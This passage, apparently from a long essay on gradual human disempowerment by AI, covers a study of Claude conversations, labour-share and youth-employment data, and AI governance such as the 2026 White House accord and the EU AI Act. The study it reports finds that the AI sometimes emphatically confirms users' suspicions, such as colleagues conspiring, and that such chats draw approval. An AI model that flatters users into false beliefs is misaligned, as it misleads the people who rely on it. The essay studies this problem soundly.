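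Moon and Boudreaux have proposed a way to measure the problem but have not yet used it in real institutions. RAND is still developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new model affects human decisions. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest requiring a minimum human presence in decisions about democratic governance, the armed forces and critical infrastructure, and testing whether an organisation could return to human decision-making. The test may be easier to start with. For example, a benefits office could switch off its software for a day and see how many claims its staff could still process.

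### What people hand over to a chatbot

There is more evidence about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the gradual disempowerment paper.

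They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade her that the forest is worthless scrub, or pressure her into putting jobs above wildlife when she doesn't believe that. Or, if she is short of time, she might ask it to write her comment to the planners, and the comment might not express what she thinks.

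By this definition, losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still gets where she wants to go. This concern is narrower than Margaret Mitchell's concern about lost skills.

A chat seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, from none to severe. A small Claude model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model rated the rest. This kept people's chats private, but it also meant that Claude models were rating conversations with Claude. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

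Severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or important personal actions were rarer, though each kind appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Clear signs that a user had actually come to believe something false and acted on it appeared in 0.048%, roughly 720 conversations in the sample. In another 0.018%, about 270, users acted on the AI's advice or sent its words and then showed signs of regret, with some saying that a message "wasn't me".

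These percentages are small, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 would involve severe potential for distorted beliefs. The risk varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The AI rarely invented things and more often agreed emphatically with what a user already suspected, for example that colleagues were conspiring against them.

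Sharma and colleagues found two signs consistent with people gradually giving up their own judgement. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than they did other conversations. A company that trains its AI on user approval could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to.

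The trend is much weaker evidence than the rates, because it comes only from people who chose to send feedback. The mix of people sending feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI and confide in it more. The rise coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers don't claim that the models caused it. The measured rates of actual harm are probably too low, because most users who adopted a false belief never expressed regret, and people who regret a message they sent may not go back and tell the chatbot.

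The study also provides little direct evidence about leverage, since someone who lets an AI write a break-up message can still vote and go on strike. Sharma and colleagues connect its findings to leverage through teams of people and AI, which could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output no longer reflected human values. The forest example suggests a similar problem in politics. If a thousand residents asked the same AI to write to the planners, the planners could receive a thousand letters with a slant that none of the residents had chosen. They would learn less about what residents wanted, even though the consultation looked livelier.

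### Pay and first jobs

The argument about work is easier to check against official figures. If machines were replacing workers across the economy, the labour share should fall and keep falling. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that workers in the nonfarm business sector received 53.8% of its output in the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest figure in a series going back to 1947. (This is lower than the 60% or so that economists give for the whole country partly because it leaves out government, where pay makes up most of the measured output.)

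A record low fits the prediction, but the decline began long before firms had useful AI. The share was above 60% in 2000 and fell steeply over the following decade. Economists' explanations include imports, weaker unions and large companies' growing market power. AI could be adding to the decline without being its main cause.

Part of a fall in the labour share can also come from how statisticians calculate it. The Bureau divides pay by gross output, which includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Suppose a firm produces 100, pays its workers 60, spends 10 on replacing equipment and has 30 left for its owners. It then buys AI chips, which lose their value quickly, so replacement costs rise to 20, pay falls to 54 and the owners get 26. The official labour share drops from 60% to 54%, but workers' share of what remains after replacing equipment rises from 66.7% to 67.5%. Researchers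 would need to calculate the share both ways to tell whether owners were gaining at workers' expense.

Drago and Laine's theory predicts an earlier sign, that firms will stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have looked for this in payroll records. In August 2026 they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version of their work, a year earlier, put the gap at 13%. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

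The 19% gap compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in less exposed jobs, so it isn't the share of jobs that disappeared. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to 89. If the less exposed jobs had grown to 124, the exposed ones would have stayed at about 100, and young people would only have missed out on growth. Pyramid replacement could produce either pattern.

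Remote work might also explain the gap. People can do many of the jobs that AI can do from home, and beginners are harder to train when their colleagues aren't in the room, so a firm might prefer experienced staff even if it never used AI. The timing counts somewhat against this, because remote work took off in 2020 and the gap opened after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But that timing also fits the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology firms' cutbacks after a hiring boom. In the first version of their paper, the Stanford economists found that the gap remained when they left out jobs that people could do remotely, so remote work probably isn't the whole explanation.

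The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If remote work is the cause, young people should be losing ground in jobs that can be done at home but that AI does badly, and holding steady in offices where everyone comes in. If AI is the cause, the gap should follow what AI can do, wherever people work, and should gradually reach workers in their late twenties and thirties.

Other research has found no spike in unemployment among graduates, which is evidence against rapid displacement and fits what executives reported in 2026. But it doesn't contradict the Stanford finding. Suppose 30 of every 100 graduates would normally go into highly exposed jobs, and firms hire 19% fewer of them, leaving about six without the job they expected. If four work in shops or restaurants instead and one returns to university, only one becomes unemployed. The graduate unemployment rate would rise by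 about one percentage point, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary changes in the economy.

People's leverage depends partly on the kind of work they do. A graduate who works in a café has an income and can strike, but she isn't learning a skill that a bank or a ministry will need in ten years. Politicians pay close attention to unemployment, and she counts as employed, so they could miss this entirely. Counting entry-level posts in each occupation would show it sooner, as would tracking the age at which people first get a professional job.

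### Who wrote the rules

The political measurements are less exact. For any new AI rule, one can ask who wrote it, who can enforce it and who can see the result. If institutions were staying accountable, elected bodies would write most of the rules, someone outside the AI companies would enforce them, and the public would learn what inspectors found.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, does badly on all of these. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea during a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated the draft, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it among the guests at a White House lunch, and President Trump signed it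 with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

The accord fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four things the companies agreed to:

1. They will monitor their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking.
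2. An internal team will check that the monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor will check it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive the reports and oversee the work.

The accord has no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump on enforcement, saying of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other." Their rivalry gives them some reason to do so, as it does the members of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*. But the auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, and the four commitments don't require anyone to publish the findings, so the public would have to rely on the company to learn whether it had kept its word.

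On 3 December, officials met the companies and set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire its external auditor by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. This is fast for government, and outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet the deadlines.

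President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments in July and September 2023 from companies similar to the accord's signatories, and three years later the federal government was still asking for voluntary ones. A defender could say it is too early to judge the accord, since voluntary commitments often come before laws. Zuckerberg called it a start, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover much of the same ground, but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, even though some industry leaders have asked for it.

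American states have gone further. Illinois now requires safety audits by law, so a company can't drop them when they become inconvenient, and voters can remove the legislators who wrote the requirement. What the public learns will depend on how much of the audits is shared outside the company and the state government.

California passed laws in 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors, and AI companies backed the bills. Their support doesn't show that the laws are weak, since a careful company gains if its competitors also have to pay for a proper audit. But large companies may also prefer rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, or hope that an auditor's approval will help them in court.

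Validating auditors addresses a weakness in the White House accord. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from advising it. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. In 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, somebody else has to check that the auditors are willing to give them bad news. California's process could do that, provided the people who run it don't depend on the companies either.

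The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its Parliament and member governments passed the AI Act in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have to publish a summary of their training data, but most of what they tell the Commission is confidential.

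These powers also depend on leverage. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its turnover in Europe and keeps a quarter of that as profit. Leaving Europe would cost it profit equal to 5% of its total turnover every year, more than the largest fine it could face for one breach, so a threat to leave wouldn't be very believable. The threat would become more believable if European firms could no longer manage without the company's AI, as in Silicon Blackmail.

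The rules for the most advanced models mostly cover dangers that also threaten influential people, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. As with steamboats, that is probably why governments and companies have acted at all. None of the accord's four commitments would require a company to report how many people its systems had replaced, how often officials overrode those systems, or whether a town could still run its benefits office without them. Moon and Boudreaux want the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the US government, to treat the human share of decisive coalitions as one of the risks it measures. This would be a modest change and wouldn't need a treaty.

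Workers also have little say in what comes next. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. El Cronista found nothing to suggest that it would enforce the accord. The force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, but trade unions are not on the list. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.
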